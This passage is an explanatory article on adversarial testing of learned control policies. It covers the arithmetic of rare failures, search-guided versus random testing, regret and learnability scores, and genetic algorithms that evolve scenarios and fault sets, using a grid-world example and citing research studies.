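# Finding failures in learned control policies by evolving adversarial environments and disturbances

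## Learned controllers, scenarios and why random tests miss failures

Adversarial testing of a learned controller is a deliberate search, usually in simulation, for situations in which the controller fails. Such controllers steer robots, vehicles and game characters. Their rules are not written by hand but come from a training procedure that adjusts a neural network until its behaviour scores well. The result can behave properly in thousands of trials and then fail badly in one that looks much like the rest. Reading the program does not help, because training has produced its logic. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) starts from this difficulty. Formal verification, which proves a property for every possible input, works for small networks but not for networks with millions of weights, as *A Survey of Algorithms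 for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) points out. Testers therefore mostly treat the controller as a black box, running it in many situations and watching what happens. The hard part is choosing the situations. Evolutionary search, which researchers have used for this since 1993, creates new test situations from those that have already given the controller trouble.

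### A grid world

In a simple example, an agent starts in the bottom-left corner of a ten-by-ten grid and has to reach a goal in the top-right. Some squares hold walls, which block the agent, and some hold pits, which end the run. At each step the agent observes the contents of the five-by-five patch around it and the direction of the goal, then moves one square up, down, left or right. Its policy, or controller, is the function that turns the observation into the move. Frozen Lake, a small game with holes in place of pits, has the same form. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) lists it among the environments that testers commonly use.

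A simulator is a program that holds the state of the grid and computes the next state from the current one and the agent's move. One run from start to end is called a rollout, or episode. During a rollout the simulator also computes rewards, which here are +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for falling into a pit and −0.01 for every step. The sum of these rewards is the return. The shortest route takes 18 moves, so a perfect run on an open grid has a return of 0.82. Reinforcement learning trains the policy by adjusting it to increase its expected return.

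Failure, by contrast, is binary. The agent fails if it falls into a pit or has not reached the goal after 50 steps. Testers call this rule an oracle. The step limit makes it possible to tell from a single recorded run that the agent failed to reach the goal. Without a limit, no finite run could show this, because the agent might still arrive later.

An agent can have a high average return and still fail on rare occasions. Suppose the agent returns 0.82 in all but one of 100,000 rollouts, and in that one it falls into a pit after ten steps and returns −1.1. The average drops from 0.82 to 0.81998, which is too small a change to notice on a training curve.

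### What a tester can vary

A scenario is one complete test setting, consisting of the world's layout, the starting state, and any disturbances and their timing. A perturbation is a disturbance during the run that affects the agent's observations, its actions, the dynamics of the world, or other agents.

| What the tester varies | A case in the grid world |
|---|---|
| Layout | A wall closes the gap on the agent's usual route |
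| Starting state | The agent starts halfway up the left edge |
| Physical parameters | The floor is slippery, and one move in ten carries the agent a square too far |
| Sensor noise | For one step, a nearby pit shows up as open floor |
| Action noise | The policy outputs "up" and, one time in fifty, the agent moves left |
| Actuator fault | From step 12 onwards the command "right" has no effect |
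| Other agents | A cart patrols a corridor and blocks the way |

Tests of simulated machines also vary the layout, the starting state and later disturbances. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind varied the track shape for a racing car, which they described with twelve numbers, and the standing pose from which a humanoid had to stay upright. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) surveys disturbances that act after the start: changed friction or mass, noisy sensors, blocked cameras, tampered actuator commands, and unpredictable drivers and pedestrians.

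A perturbed observation does harm only if it changes what the policy does next, because a false sensor reading leaves the environment unchanged. A perturbation to the dynamics, such as a slip on the floor, moves the agent whatever the policy does, so the policy has to continue from the wrong position.

Many testers do not interfere during the run. Lin and colleagues change nothing after the agent's first action, so a scenario for their Cart Pole task, in which a moving cart has to balance a pole, consists of four numbers: the position and velocity of the cart, and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. Letting the tester choose when to interfere adds far more scenarios. If a tester can choose whether to corrupt each of the agent's 50 moves, a single layout has 2⁵⁰ patterns of corruption, about a quadrillion. The number of possible layouts is even larger, because each of the 98 squares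 other than start and goal can be open, a wall or a pit, which makes 3⁹⁸ grids, a number with 47 digits. Testers cannot try every scenario, and the obvious alternative is to draw scenarios at random.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

The failure rate, p, is the share of rollouts that end in failure when the scenarios come from a stated distribution, so it is meaningful only when that distribution is given. Suppose a generator fills the grid, making each square a wall one time in ten and a pit one time in ten, and the policy has a single flaw. At one particular place on the bottom edge, four walls can close off a dead end three squares deep, with a pit beside its mouth. The agent walks in, turns round, comes out and takes the first opening it meets, which is the pit, although there is a safe way round one square further back. This failure requires four particular squares to be walls and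 a fifth to be a pit. Counting only those five squares, the generator produces the arrangement in one layout in 100,000, but the same policy would fail every day in a building full of such dead ends.

How many random rollouts does it take to see this failure? If they are independent, the chance that n of them all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants a 95% chance of at least one failure needs that number to fall to 0.05:

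n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation holds because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. With p at 1 in 100,000 the answer is 299,572 rollouts, or 300,000 in round numbers. The average wait for a first failure is shorter, 1/p or 100,000 rollouts, but averages are poor comfort here. A batch of 100,000 rollouts comes back clean 37% of the time, and a batch of 10,000 comes back clean nine times in ten. Even 200,000 rollouts show nothing in about 14% of cases. (Uesato and colleagues put that last figure above 50% in their appendix, which is a slip: the limit they derive there, e⁻², gives 13.5%.)

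The same formula also gives an upper bound on the failure rate when a test finds no failures. If the true rate p were above 3/n, n rollouts would produce a failure with at least 95% probability. Zero failures in n rollouts therefore support only the claim that p is below about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 100,000 rollouts without a failure, the bound is 3 in 100,000, three times the true rate in the example. Lowering it to 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 rollouts without a failure, and a policy with the flaw described above would pass that test only one time in twenty.

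The median humanoid policy that Uesato and colleagues tested fell about once in 110,000 episodes, after training for somewhat under 300,000. By the 3/p rule, a tester needs 330,000 random episodes to be reasonably sure of seeing a fall, which is more than the policy took to train. Their motivating example is a car company that judges that one crash cancels the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. To show that its crash rate is below 1 in 100 million per mile, the company would need to drive 300 million miles without a crash, by the same rule.

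Random tests also fail at the simpler task of telling a safe policy from a less safe one. Uesato and colleagues randomly tested 50 versions of a humanoid policy saved at different points in training. Thirty-six of them never failed, so the testers had no way to rank those 36. Choosing the latest version would not have solved the problem, since the failure rate did not fall steadily during training.

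### Search instead of sampling

Random testing chooses each test without using earlier results. A search uses those results to choose the next test, so it needs a score that distinguishes a near miss from a success with a wide margin.

Under generous assumptions, a score-guided search finds the whole fatal pattern in the grid world in about 2,240 rollouts on average, compared with 100,000 for random drawing. The search starts from a layout with none of the five fatal squares in place. On each try, it picks one of the 98 squares, refills it as the generator would, runs the policy, and keeps the change only if the score rises. If every correct square raises the score, perhaps because the agent wanders longer or passes closer to the pit, a useful change occurs on average once in 196 tries when five squares are missing and once in 980 when one is missing. If the score instead stays flat until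 all five squares are right, the search loses its advantage and may even do worse than random drawing, because it keeps testing layouts close to ones it has already tried.

Uesato and colleagues trained a second network to predict failure, using the falls and crashes of earlier, weaker versions of the same agent. For each test of the humanoid, they drew 10,000 starting poses, which took almost no computing time, and ran only the pose with the highest predicted risk. The median number of episodes to the first fall dropped from 110,000 with random testing to 33, and on the driving task the median to the first crash dropped from 1,000 to 5. The humanoid search took 6 minutes of computing time, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, compared with 77 hours for random testing.

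Lin and colleagues found that random testing can beat searches guided by the agent's reward. They tested well-trained agents, which failed between 56 and 226 times in 100,000 random tests, and counted the tests each method needed to find a first failure. On Cart Pole, random testing needed 492 on average, while three reward-guided searches needed between 1,600 and 2,350. Every successful Cart Pole run earns the same reward, so reward could not guide these searches towards failures. The method that Lin and colleagues propose needed only 63 tests. It ignores reward, spreads its tests evenly and starts with the settings that look hardest from the task description. On another task, in which an underpowered car has to climb out of a valley, tests close to a failure also earn low rewards. One of the reward-guided searches needed 96 tests on this task, compared with 444 for the method of Lin and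 colleagues and 2,177 for random testing.

Spreading tests out is not enough by itself. *FATE-VLA* (2026) compared random sampling with a method that only maximises variety, on robot models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The two methods' failure rates differed by at most 1.5 percentage points on every model whose failure rate was not already at the ceiling. Adding complexity to the search can even make it worse. The testing tool MDPFuzz mutates earlier test cases and favours those that lead to unfamiliar states. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) repeated the original experiments and found that a simpler version that did not model unfamiliar states did better in three of four use cases and used fewer resources.

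### Finding a failure and estimating a rate

A failure found by search shows that the policy can fail. A drawback of search is that the number of failures it finds does not measure how often the policy will fail.

Corso and colleagues formally distinguish three tasks. Falsification is the search for any disturbance that makes the system violate its specification. The second task is to find the most likely such disturbance. The third, failure probability estimation, is to estimate how often the system would fail if disturbances occurred as they do in the real world. A result from Uesato and colleagues shows how much the first and third tasks differ. If a tester knew the exact chance of failure in every scenario, the fastest way to find a failure would be to repeatedly run the scenario with the highest chance of failure, but this would tell the tester almost nothing about the overall failure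 rate.

*Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) compares directed and random search on models in a robot's software. For one model, 26.3% of the perturbations tried by directed search caused a failure, against 9.9% for random search. For the most robust model, the figures were 10.4% and 1.5%. Both methods tested the same software, so the difference comes from the search. Even the random-search figures apply only to the range of perturbations the testers allowed.

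A long list of failures may also come from only a few flaws. Once one of the searches that Lin and colleagues ran had found a failure, it concentrated on mutated copies of it. On Cart Pole, it collected many failures but missed a separate region of them. In the grid world, such a search could report a thousand fatal layouts that share the same dead end and differ in the clutter in the far corner.

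Testers can use importance sampling to estimate a failure rate from failures found by search, weighting each result by how likely its scenario was to occur without the search. This takes far more episodes than finding one failure. Uesato and colleagues needed 33 episodes to find a fall by the humanoid. To estimate its failure rate within a factor of three at 95% confidence, they needed 15,000 guided episodes, compared with 510,000 for random testing.

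Even one genuine failure is useful to engineers who want to improve the policy. The Stanford AI Lab describes a design cycle in which failures from one round of testing help engineers fix the next version, and evolutionary testing fits into that cycle. In the grid world, a tester generates a batch of layouts, runs the policy in each, scores the runs, and selects the layouts where the policy did worst as parents of the next batch. When the policy fails, the tester checks that the failure is real, because no policy could succeed if walls seal off the goal. The tester then looks for the cause, perhaps by removing the pit or one of the four walls and rerunning the layout. Engineers repair the policy or retrain it on layouts with dead ends, and the search starts again because the new policy can have new flaws. For example, the agent may now avoid every narrow corridor, including the one that leads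 to the goal.

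## What the search is told to maximise

A search for failures ranks scenarios by a score. The simplest score is 1 if the policy fails and 0 if it succeeds. This measures what the tester cares about, but in the grid world it stays at 0 until all five fatal squares are in place, so it can't guide the search towards them.

A search can also find failures easily in worlds that no policy could solve. The goal in the top-right corner has two neighbouring squares, and the random generator puts a wall or a pit on each of them one time in five, so it blocks both in 4% of layouts. The same is true of the start square, so about 8% of random layouts are unsolvable because of these four squares alone. (The figure of 1 in 100,000 for the dead end excludes such layouts.) A search that only maximised failure would meet an unsolvable layout after about 13 random draws, and no other layout could score higher.

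Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, trained one network to build mazes for another to solve and rewarded the builder when the solver's return was low. The builder learned to make mazes with unreachable goals. In a second experiment, the adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated one-legged robot. The cap on the adversary's strength rose over 300 rounds of training until it matched the robot's strength, after which the robot's reward stayed at zero. Random generation can be just as wasteful when both the task and the environment vary. Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, paired random instructions with random rooms, so an agent might be told to open a red door in a room with no doors. Most pairs were unsolvable, and a policy trained on them solved almost none of the test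 problems.

### Scores that register a near miss

Testers guide the search by replacing the yes-or-no signal with a graded one. For collisions, they can record the smallest distance between the agent and the obstacle during the run. If the patrolling cart comes within five squares of the agent in one layout and within two in another, the second layout is the better starting point for new layouts, even though the agent reaches the goal in both.

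The same idea extends to any safety rule that compares a measured quantity with a limit. Take the rule "always stay at least two squares from the cart". At each step the tester computes the distance minus two, and the smallest of these values is the margin for the run. A closest approach of five squares gives a margin of 3. A closest approach of one square gives −1, which means the agent broke the rule. If something must happen at least once, such as coming within one square of the goal, the tester computes one minus the distance at each step and takes the largest value. An agent that never gets nearer than four squares therefore has a margin of −3. When two rules must both hold, the tester uses the smaller margin. Engineers often write such rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time, and call the margin the robustness of the run.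 Margins can have different units, such as metres of clearance and degrees of tilt, so the tester has to scale them to compare them, and the scaling partly determines which failures the search will find.

Lost reward is a third graded signal, and it needs no new measurements. In a maze experiment in *Learning to Design Games* (2017), a program redraws the map to make an agent's route to the exit longer. The agent's return is minus the length of its path, so each extra step lowers the return, even in runs that reach the exit. This works only where successful runs earn different rewards, which rules out tasks like Cart Pole.

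Near misses can also mislead the search, because an agent that habitually walks along the edges of pits comes within one square of failure in every run but may never fall in. A more serious problem is that graded signals still give high scores to unsolvable worlds. An agent cut off from its goal wanders until time runs out, so it loses a lot of reward and misses the goal by a wide margin.

### Regret

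Regret compares the policy with what was possible. Write U(π, θ) for the expected return of policy π in scenario θ, and B(θ) for the return of the best possible policy in that scenario. Then

regret(π, θ) = B(θ) − U(π, θ)

If the goal is out of reach, the best policy fails too, so the difference is small or zero. The term B(θ) therefore rewards the adversary for keeping the goal reachable.

Two ways of playing the game follow. In the minimax-return game, the adversary picks the scenario with the lowest return, and the designer of the policy prepares for the worst:

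choose π to maximise the minimum over θ of U(π, θ)

In the minimax-regret game the adversary picks the scenario where the policy falls furthest short of the best:

choose π to minimise the maximum over θ of regret(π, θ)

Dennis and colleagues give a small example in which worst-case return and worst-case regret favour different policies. One policy does nothing and earns 0 in both of two worlds. Another earns 100 in the first world and −1 in the second, where no policy can succeed. The idle policy has the better worst-case return, 0 against −1, but it gives up 100 points in the first world to save one in the second. Its worst-case regret is therefore 100, while the other policy's is only 1.

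Averaging also fails in another of their examples, which has five worlds. One policy earns 75 in every world, which counts as success. Each of its rivals earns 100 in four worlds and 0 in the other, for an average of 80. Choosing the highest average therefore selects a policy that is certain to fail in one world. Minimising worst-case regret instead selects the steady policy, whose regret is 25, compared with 100 for each rival.

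Regret also tends to be higher for simple failures. In the grid world, a policy that runs out of time has a return of −0.5. If the shortest route takes 18 steps, the best possible return is 0.82, so the policy's regret is 0.82 + 0.5 = 1.32. If the shortest route takes 40 steps, its regret is only 1.10. Where speed earns a bonus, regret is therefore highest in the easiest scenarios that the policy fails, which are also the ones an engineer looking for a cause would pick.

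### The guarantee and its conditions

Dennis and colleagues prove that a minimax-regret policy succeeds in every scenario where success is possible, provided that three conditions hold:

- Every return counts as either a success or a failure, and the worst success pays more than the best failure.
- The spread of returns among successes, and the spread among failures, are both smaller than the gap between the worst success and the best failure.
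- Some single policy exists that succeeds wherever success is possible.

The proof uses the policy in the third condition. Its regret is always less than the gap, C, because it is at most the spread among successes in solvable scenarios and at most the spread among failures in unsolvable ones. The minimax-regret policy has the lowest worst-case regret of any policy, so its regret is also always less than C. Failing in a solvable scenario would give it a regret of at least C, so it never fails in one.

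The grid world narrowly misses the second condition. Successes there return between 0.5, for reaching the goal on step 50, and 0.82. Failures return between −1.5, for falling into a pit on step 50, and −0.5, for running out of time. The gap between the worst success and the best failure is 1. The spread among failures is also 1, but the theorem requires it to be smaller than the gap. Lowering the pit penalty from 1 to 0.9 would satisfy the condition. The third condition is harder to check. The agent sees only a five-by-five patch, so two layouts can look identical at a fork but require opposite turns. If the wrong turn leaves too little time to come back, no policy can solve both.

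A second theorem links minimax regret to training. It involves the policy, the adversary and the reference policy that the adversary compares it with. If the three reach an equilibrium in which none can gain by changing, and the adversary and reference policy respond to the policy as a team, the policy is a minimax-regret policy. Training is not guaranteed to reach this equilibrium, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that learning with several agents may not converge.

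The inequalities also help when the policy is finished and the tester plays only the adversary's half of the game. If each scenario has one fixed outcome and the first two conditions hold, regret is at least C only in scenarios where the policy fails and another policy could have succeeded.

### Estimating regret

Regret is hard to compute because B(θ), the best achievable return, differs from one scenario to the next. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* that nobody can know the true regret without an oracle that supplies it. In a small maze, a shortest-path program can serve as the oracle. For a walking robot, finding B(θ) means solving a new control problem for each scenario, and a search may go through millions of scenarios.

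Dennis and colleagues replace the best policy with a second learning agent, the antagonist. Their method, PAIRED, takes the antagonist's best return over several runs and subtracts the average return of the policy under test. If the antagonist reaches the goal, the scenario is solvable. The estimate fails when both agents have the same weakness, or when one lags behind the other. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, found that it failed on a car-racing task. The adversary settled on easy tracks where the antagonist was ahead, and after 5 million steps the agent under test still could not drive simple round tracks.

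Cheaper estimates use only the policy's own runs. They rely on a value function V, a network trained alongside the policy to predict the remaining return from the current observation. After each step the prediction proves too low or too high by

δₜ = rₜ + γV(oₜ₊₁) − V(oₜ)

where rₜ is the reward, oₜ the observation and γ a discount slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A weighted sum of these errors from step t onwards, Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …, with λ between 0 and 1, is the advantage: how much better than predicted things went from there.

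Positive value loss, which Jiang and colleagues proposed as a stand-in for regret, averages the advantage over the T steps of the run and counts negative values as zero:

PVL = (1/T) Σₜ max(Aₜ, 0)

It is high where the policy did better than expected. A hard scenario usually brings unpleasant surprises, which this score throws away.

Their other stand-in, maximum Monte Carlo, compares the predictions with the highest return the policy has ever had in that scenario:

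MaxMC = (1/T) Σₜ (Rmax − V(oₜ))

This looks more like regret, but Rmax approaches B(θ) only if the policy has tried the scenario often and done well at least once, which it has not in the hardest scenarios. *PACE* (2026) adds that errors in the value function distort positive value loss, and that Monte Carlo scores are noisy and take a lot of computation.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested these estimates on 2,500 scenarios for a simulated robot that navigates by laser range readings. The scenarios were spread evenly from those the robot never solved to those it always solved. MaxMC rose slightly with the success rate, and positive value loss was so noisy that it ranked scenarios the robot had already mastered alongside those it solved only sometimes. Maximising either score could therefore produce a collection of scenarios the robot already solves. Rutherford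 and colleagues suspect that the problem is the value function, which has little information when the robot sees so little of its surroundings, rather than regret itself. When they restricted the choice to solvable scenarios and used the failure rate there as near-exact regret, training on the highest-scoring scenarios worked about as well as their own method.

### Learnability and four mazes

That method scores a scenario by its learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the policy's success rate in that scenario. Rutherford and colleagues justify the formula in three ways. First, the chance of a successful run to learn from is p and the room for improvement is 1 − p, so their product approximates the expected gain from training. Second, earlier researchers had derived the same expression for two simple learning problems. Third, the expression is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, so it measures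 how inconsistent the policy is.

In four example mazes, a policy receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Walls seal off the goal in maze A. Maze B has a route to the goal, but the policy never finds it. The policy solves maze C half the time and maze D 95% of the time.

| Maze | Failure rate | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: unsolvable | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B: solvable, never solved | 1 | 1 | 0 |
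| C: solved half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| D: solved 95% of the time | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0475 |

B has the highest regret and C has the highest learnability. A and B tie for the highest failure rate, but once engineers retrain the policy and it learns to solve B, only A remains at the top. D does not rank first on any of the three measures, although it may matter most after deployment if the policy encounters it every day.

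Learnability is a score for choosing training material, and it can miss failures. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that it gives zero to difficult scenarios that are feasible but that the policy has not yet solved, such as maze B. Estimating learnability also takes many rollouts. With only ten runs of maze D, there is a 60% chance that all of them succeed and the tester records a learnability of zero. If neither the world nor the policy has any randomness, p is always 0 or 1 and every scenario scores zero. Policies in training usually choose their moves partly at random, but a finished controller often does not.

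The success rate also may not distinguish a scenario that is too hard from one whose goal the agent ignores. Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, used learnability for a survival game and found that agents ignored a scenario's goal to collect easier rewards nearby, so they added a large bonus for reaching the goal.

### Maximised negative advantage

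Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, start from the observation that hard scenarios go worse than expected. Their score looks for moments when the policy had good prospects and lost them. Starting from step t, let qₖ be the discounted reward collected over the next k steps plus the discounted value predicted at that point. The loss over n steps is the best prospect along the way minus the prospect at the end:

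Gₜ(n) = max(q₀, q₁, …, qₙ) − qₙ

Suppose an agent starts with a predicted return of 0.6, reaches a fork where the prediction rises to 0.8, and takes a wrong turn that lowers it to 0.3. Ignoring discounts and step costs, the loss over the two steps is 0.5. Positive value loss with λ = 0 counts the rise of 0.2 but not the fall.

The reasoning behind the score is that, in a world without randomness, another agent could repeat the recorded moves as far as the best point and continue from there with the old policy. The best possible return is therefore at least as high as the best prospect, if the value predictions are correct. Mead and colleagues average the losses over different n, with weights (1 − λ)λⁿ, and over all steps of the run:

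MNA = C · (1/T) Σₜ Σₙ (1 − λ)λⁿ Gₜ(n)

The factor C is 0 if the policy has never solved the scenario and 1 otherwise. It prevents an over-optimistic value function from giving high scores to unsolvable scenarios, so maze B again scores zero.

Mead and colleagues compared the scores by training agents on scenarios that each score had selected, then testing those agents on hand-made puzzles they had not seen. One selection method replays high-scoring random scenarios, and the other also mutates them. The table gives the share of test puzzles solved, averaged over eight training runs. In the key mazes, a locked door blocks the way. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle.

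| Test puzzles | Selection | PVL | MaxMC | MNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mazes | Replay | 75% | 83% | 92% |
| Plain mazes | Replay and mutation | 87% | 86% | 91% |
| Key mazes | Replay | 3% | 29% | 84% |
| Key mazes | Replay and mutation | 45% | 72% | 90% |
| Sokoban | Replay | 13% | 36% | 36% |
| Sokoban | Replay and mutation | 16% | 51% | 21% |

Training on unselected random scenarios gave 76% on plain mazes, 52% on key mazes and 0% on Sokoban. Selection by learnability gave 88%, 68% and 2%. The new score makes the largest difference on key mazes, where random layouts seldom require the agent to fetch the key, so the score has to pick out the few that do. On plain mazes its lead over learnability is within the margin of error. In Sokoban, where most random puzzles are impossible and the possible ones tend to be hard, it does clearly worse than MaxMC once mutation is added. Mead and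 colleagues suggest that MaxMC may suit domains where many of the solvable scenarios are hard. All these figures measure how well agents learned, so they are indirect evidence of how closely a score tracks regret.

In a further experiment, Mead and colleagues trained a generator to maximise each score directly, instead of picking the highest-scoring scenarios from a random batch. With MNA, the resulting agents solved 96% of the plain mazes and 93% of the key mazes. With PVL or MaxMC, they did no better than agents trained on random scenarios, and generally did worse. A flawed score can still be useful for sorting random scenarios, because few of them get a high score through the flaw, but a strong optimiser produces scenarios that do.

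Maze B is a genuine failure that happens every time, so any score that requires a past success by the tested policy will miss it. Finding it requires information from outside the policy. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* trains a classifier to predict which scenarios are feasible. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, tested a football-playing policy against a set of other trained policies and searched for match positions where one of them did much better than the tested policy. Such a reference policy need not be optimal, since it only has to succeed where the tested policy fails, but positions that defeat all the reference policies still look unsolvable.

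## Genetic algorithms that evolve scenarios

A genetic algorithm runs the policy in each of a population of scenarios, breeds new scenarios from the highest-scoring ones, and repeats. The search that changed one square of the grid world at a time could only improve a single layout. A genetic algorithm can also combine half of one promising layout with half of another, which sometimes produces a failure that neither half causes alone.

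### One generation

The tester first needs an encoding, a way of writing a layout as numbers. In the grid world, three numbers can describe an obstacle. The first is 0 for a wall or 1 for a pit, and the other two are its column and row, counted from the bottom-left corner. For example, (0, 8, 1) is a wall in the eighth column of the bottom row. The agent starts at (1, 1) and its goal is at (10, 10). The fatal dead end consists of walls at (5, 2), (6, 2), (7, 2) and (8, 1) and a pit at (4, 2). The agent turns back at (7, 1) and steps up into the pit from (4, 1).

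With a population of 100 such lists, one generation goes like this:

1. **Run.** The tester turns each list back into a layout and runs the policy in it, several times if the policy or the world behaves randomly.
2. **Score.** Each layout receives a fitness, such as the reward the agent lost or how close it came to a pit.
3. **Archive.** The tester copies every layout in which the policy failed to a separate store, so that later breeding cannot destroy it.
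4. **Select.** The algorithm draws three layouts at random and makes the fittest of them a parent. Parents come from the better half of the population seven times in eight, but a weak layout still has a chance.
5. **Cross over.** The algorithm cuts two parents at the same point and swaps the parts after the cut, which gives two children.
6. **Mutate.** Each entry in a child changes with a probability of one over the length of the list. A list of five entries therefore changes in one place on average, and about a third of the time it does not change at all.

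The children then replace most of the population. The algorithm usually keeps a few of the fittest layouts unchanged, so the best score never gets worse. Twenty generations of 100 layouts require 2,000 rollouts, or 20,000 if each layout needs ten runs.

The next table shows a crossover between two lists of five obstacles, with the cut after the third.

| Layout | Before the cut | After the cut | What the agent does |
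|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A | pit (4, 2), wall (5, 2), wall (6, 2) | wall (2, 7), pit (7, 6) | Passes beside the first pit and reaches the goal in 18 steps |
| Parent B | wall (3, 8), pit (5, 6), wall (8, 9) | wall (7, 2), wall (8, 1) | Turns back once and reaches the goal in 20 steps |
| Child 1 | pit (4, 2), wall (5, 2), wall (6, 2) | wall (7, 2), wall (8, 1) | Falls into the pit on step 10 |
| Child 2 | wall (3, 8), pit (5, 6), wall (8, 9) | wall (2, 7), pit (7, 6) | Reaches the goal in 18 steps |

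Neither parent makes the agent fail. Mutation alone is unlikely to turn parent A into the first child, because it would have to change both of A's last two obstacles into exactly the right walls. Redrawing both at random has about a one in 19,000 chance of success, and getting only one right does not raise the score. Crossover can copy both walls from parent B in a single step, but parent B must already exist, and only one of the four possible cuts produces the fatal layout.

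Parent A also has to survive selection. Its agent loses no reward, so a search that scored scenarios only by lost reward would rank it the same as an empty grid. It stays in the population only if the search also scores how close the agent comes to a pit.

### Choosing the encoding

The encoding affects which combinations survive crossover. Suppose the tester instead writes the layout as 98 numbers, one for each square other than start and goal, reading the grid row by row. The five fatal squares then fall within ten consecutive numbers, and 9 of the 97 possible cuts separate them. Reading the same grid column by column spreads them over 40 numbers, and 39 of the 97 cuts separate them. Crossover can therefore break up a complete dead end about four times as often with the column encoding, although the layout is the same.

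Encodings can also restrict the search to scenarios that make sense. *PAFOT* (2024), a method for testing self-driving cars, draws an imaginary grid of nine positions around the tested car and has the other vehicles move between them. Each scenario is a short series of positions close to the car, so the search does not cover traffic several streets away. But the encoding also cannot describe a danger that starts farther from the car.

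In *Optimising Worlds to Evaluate and Influence Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Everett, Cobb and colleagues (2019) learned the encoding by training a neural network to compress worlds from a hand-written generator into a few numbers and rebuild worlds from those numbers. They then searched over the numbers with an evolution strategy, a relative of the genetic algorithm that samples candidates around a centre, then moves the centre and reshapes the range it samples from towards the candidates that score best. On a racing task, the search found a track with many sharp corners on which the agent consistently crashed and earned a reward of 0.13, compared with 0.99 on the easiest track. On a task in which four agents harvest resources, it lowered their reward from an average of 0.61 to 0.05 by spreading the resources out so that they regrew slowly.

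Slightly changing the compressed numbers tends to produce another plausible track, while slightly changing individual pixels may not produce a track at all. But the search can only reach environments the network has learned to generate. Everett and colleagues also trained new racing agents on tracks with a high crash rate. The share of episodes that ended in a crash fell from 0.11 to 0.04, and the reward fell by 5% because the new agents drove more slowly. The Genetic Curriculum algorithm also evolves training scenarios.

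### The smallest set of faults

Genetic algorithms were first used in this field to search through combinations of faults. Schultz, Grefenstette and De Jong (1993), in *Test and evaluation by genetic algorithms*, tested the control software of an autonomous vehicle in a simulator. Each scenario included faults that strike the vehicle, and the algorithm searched for combinations that made the controller behave in noteworthy ways. They used it to look for the smallest set of faults that degrades the vehicle's performance and the largest set the vehicle can tolerate without significant loss.

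A genetic algorithm suits this search because a set of faults is easy to encode. With 20 possible faults, a scenario can be a string of 20 ones and zeros, which gives about a million combinations. To find the smallest harmful set, the fitness function can reward lost performance and subtract a little for each fault. To find the largest tolerable set, it can reward each fault and subtract a lot once performance drops.

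Engineers can use a small harmful set of faults to decide which components to protect first, and a large tolerable set to get a rough idea of how much margin the design has. But a vehicle that tolerates a large set may still fail when only some of those faults are present, because faults can cancel out. For example, if a sensor reads two degrees too far left and the steering pulls two degrees too far right, the vehicle may drive straight with both faults but veer with only one.

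More recent testing software also lets a genetic algorithm search scenarios and injected faults together, so it can pair a sensor failure with the situation where that failure does the most harm.

### Mazes that should have been easy

In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues optimised the structure of three-dimensional mazes to find ones in which navigation agents fail. The agents explored the mazes from a first-person view, a task on which such agents had reached human-level performance on average. The search found some surprisingly simple mazes in which the agents did not find the goal. These failures are harder to attribute to the difficulty of the maze than failures in complicated mazes.

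*Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes the two approaches that DeepMind used at the time to test reinforcement learning agents. One trains a network to predict failure, as Uesato and colleagues did with the humanoid. The other searches, without using derivatives, for settings that minimise the agent's expected reward. Like a genetic algorithm, it changes the maze, runs the agent and compares the rewards, so it needs no access to the agent's network.

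Random sampling almost never produced mazes with a high chance of failure, but the directed search found some where the chance was close to 1. The failures persisted after the researchers removed many of the walls. In the grid world, a tester could do the same by deleting obstacles one at a time and keeping each deletion if the failure still occurs. A layout of thirty obstacles might shrink to the five that form the dead end. The result resembles the smallest harmful set of faults that Schultz and colleagues looked for, and it is much easier for an engineer to understand than the original layout.

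Ruderman and colleagues also found that the failures transferred between agents, including agents with significantly different network architectures. This makes the agents' training mazes a more likely cause than a quirk of one network's weights. If a generator rarely produces dead ends, for example, every agent that learns from its mazes gets little practice in getting out of one. Transfer also lets testers search for mazes that make a small, fast agent fail, then try those mazes on a larger agent that takes more compute to run.

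### Breeding recorded episodes

Running the simulator often takes more computation than any other part of a search. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) presents STARLA, which reduces this computation by evolving recordings of episodes instead of starting conditions. An episode is a list of pairs, each made up of a state and the action the agent took in it. Crossover joins the beginning of one recording to the end of another without running the simulator.

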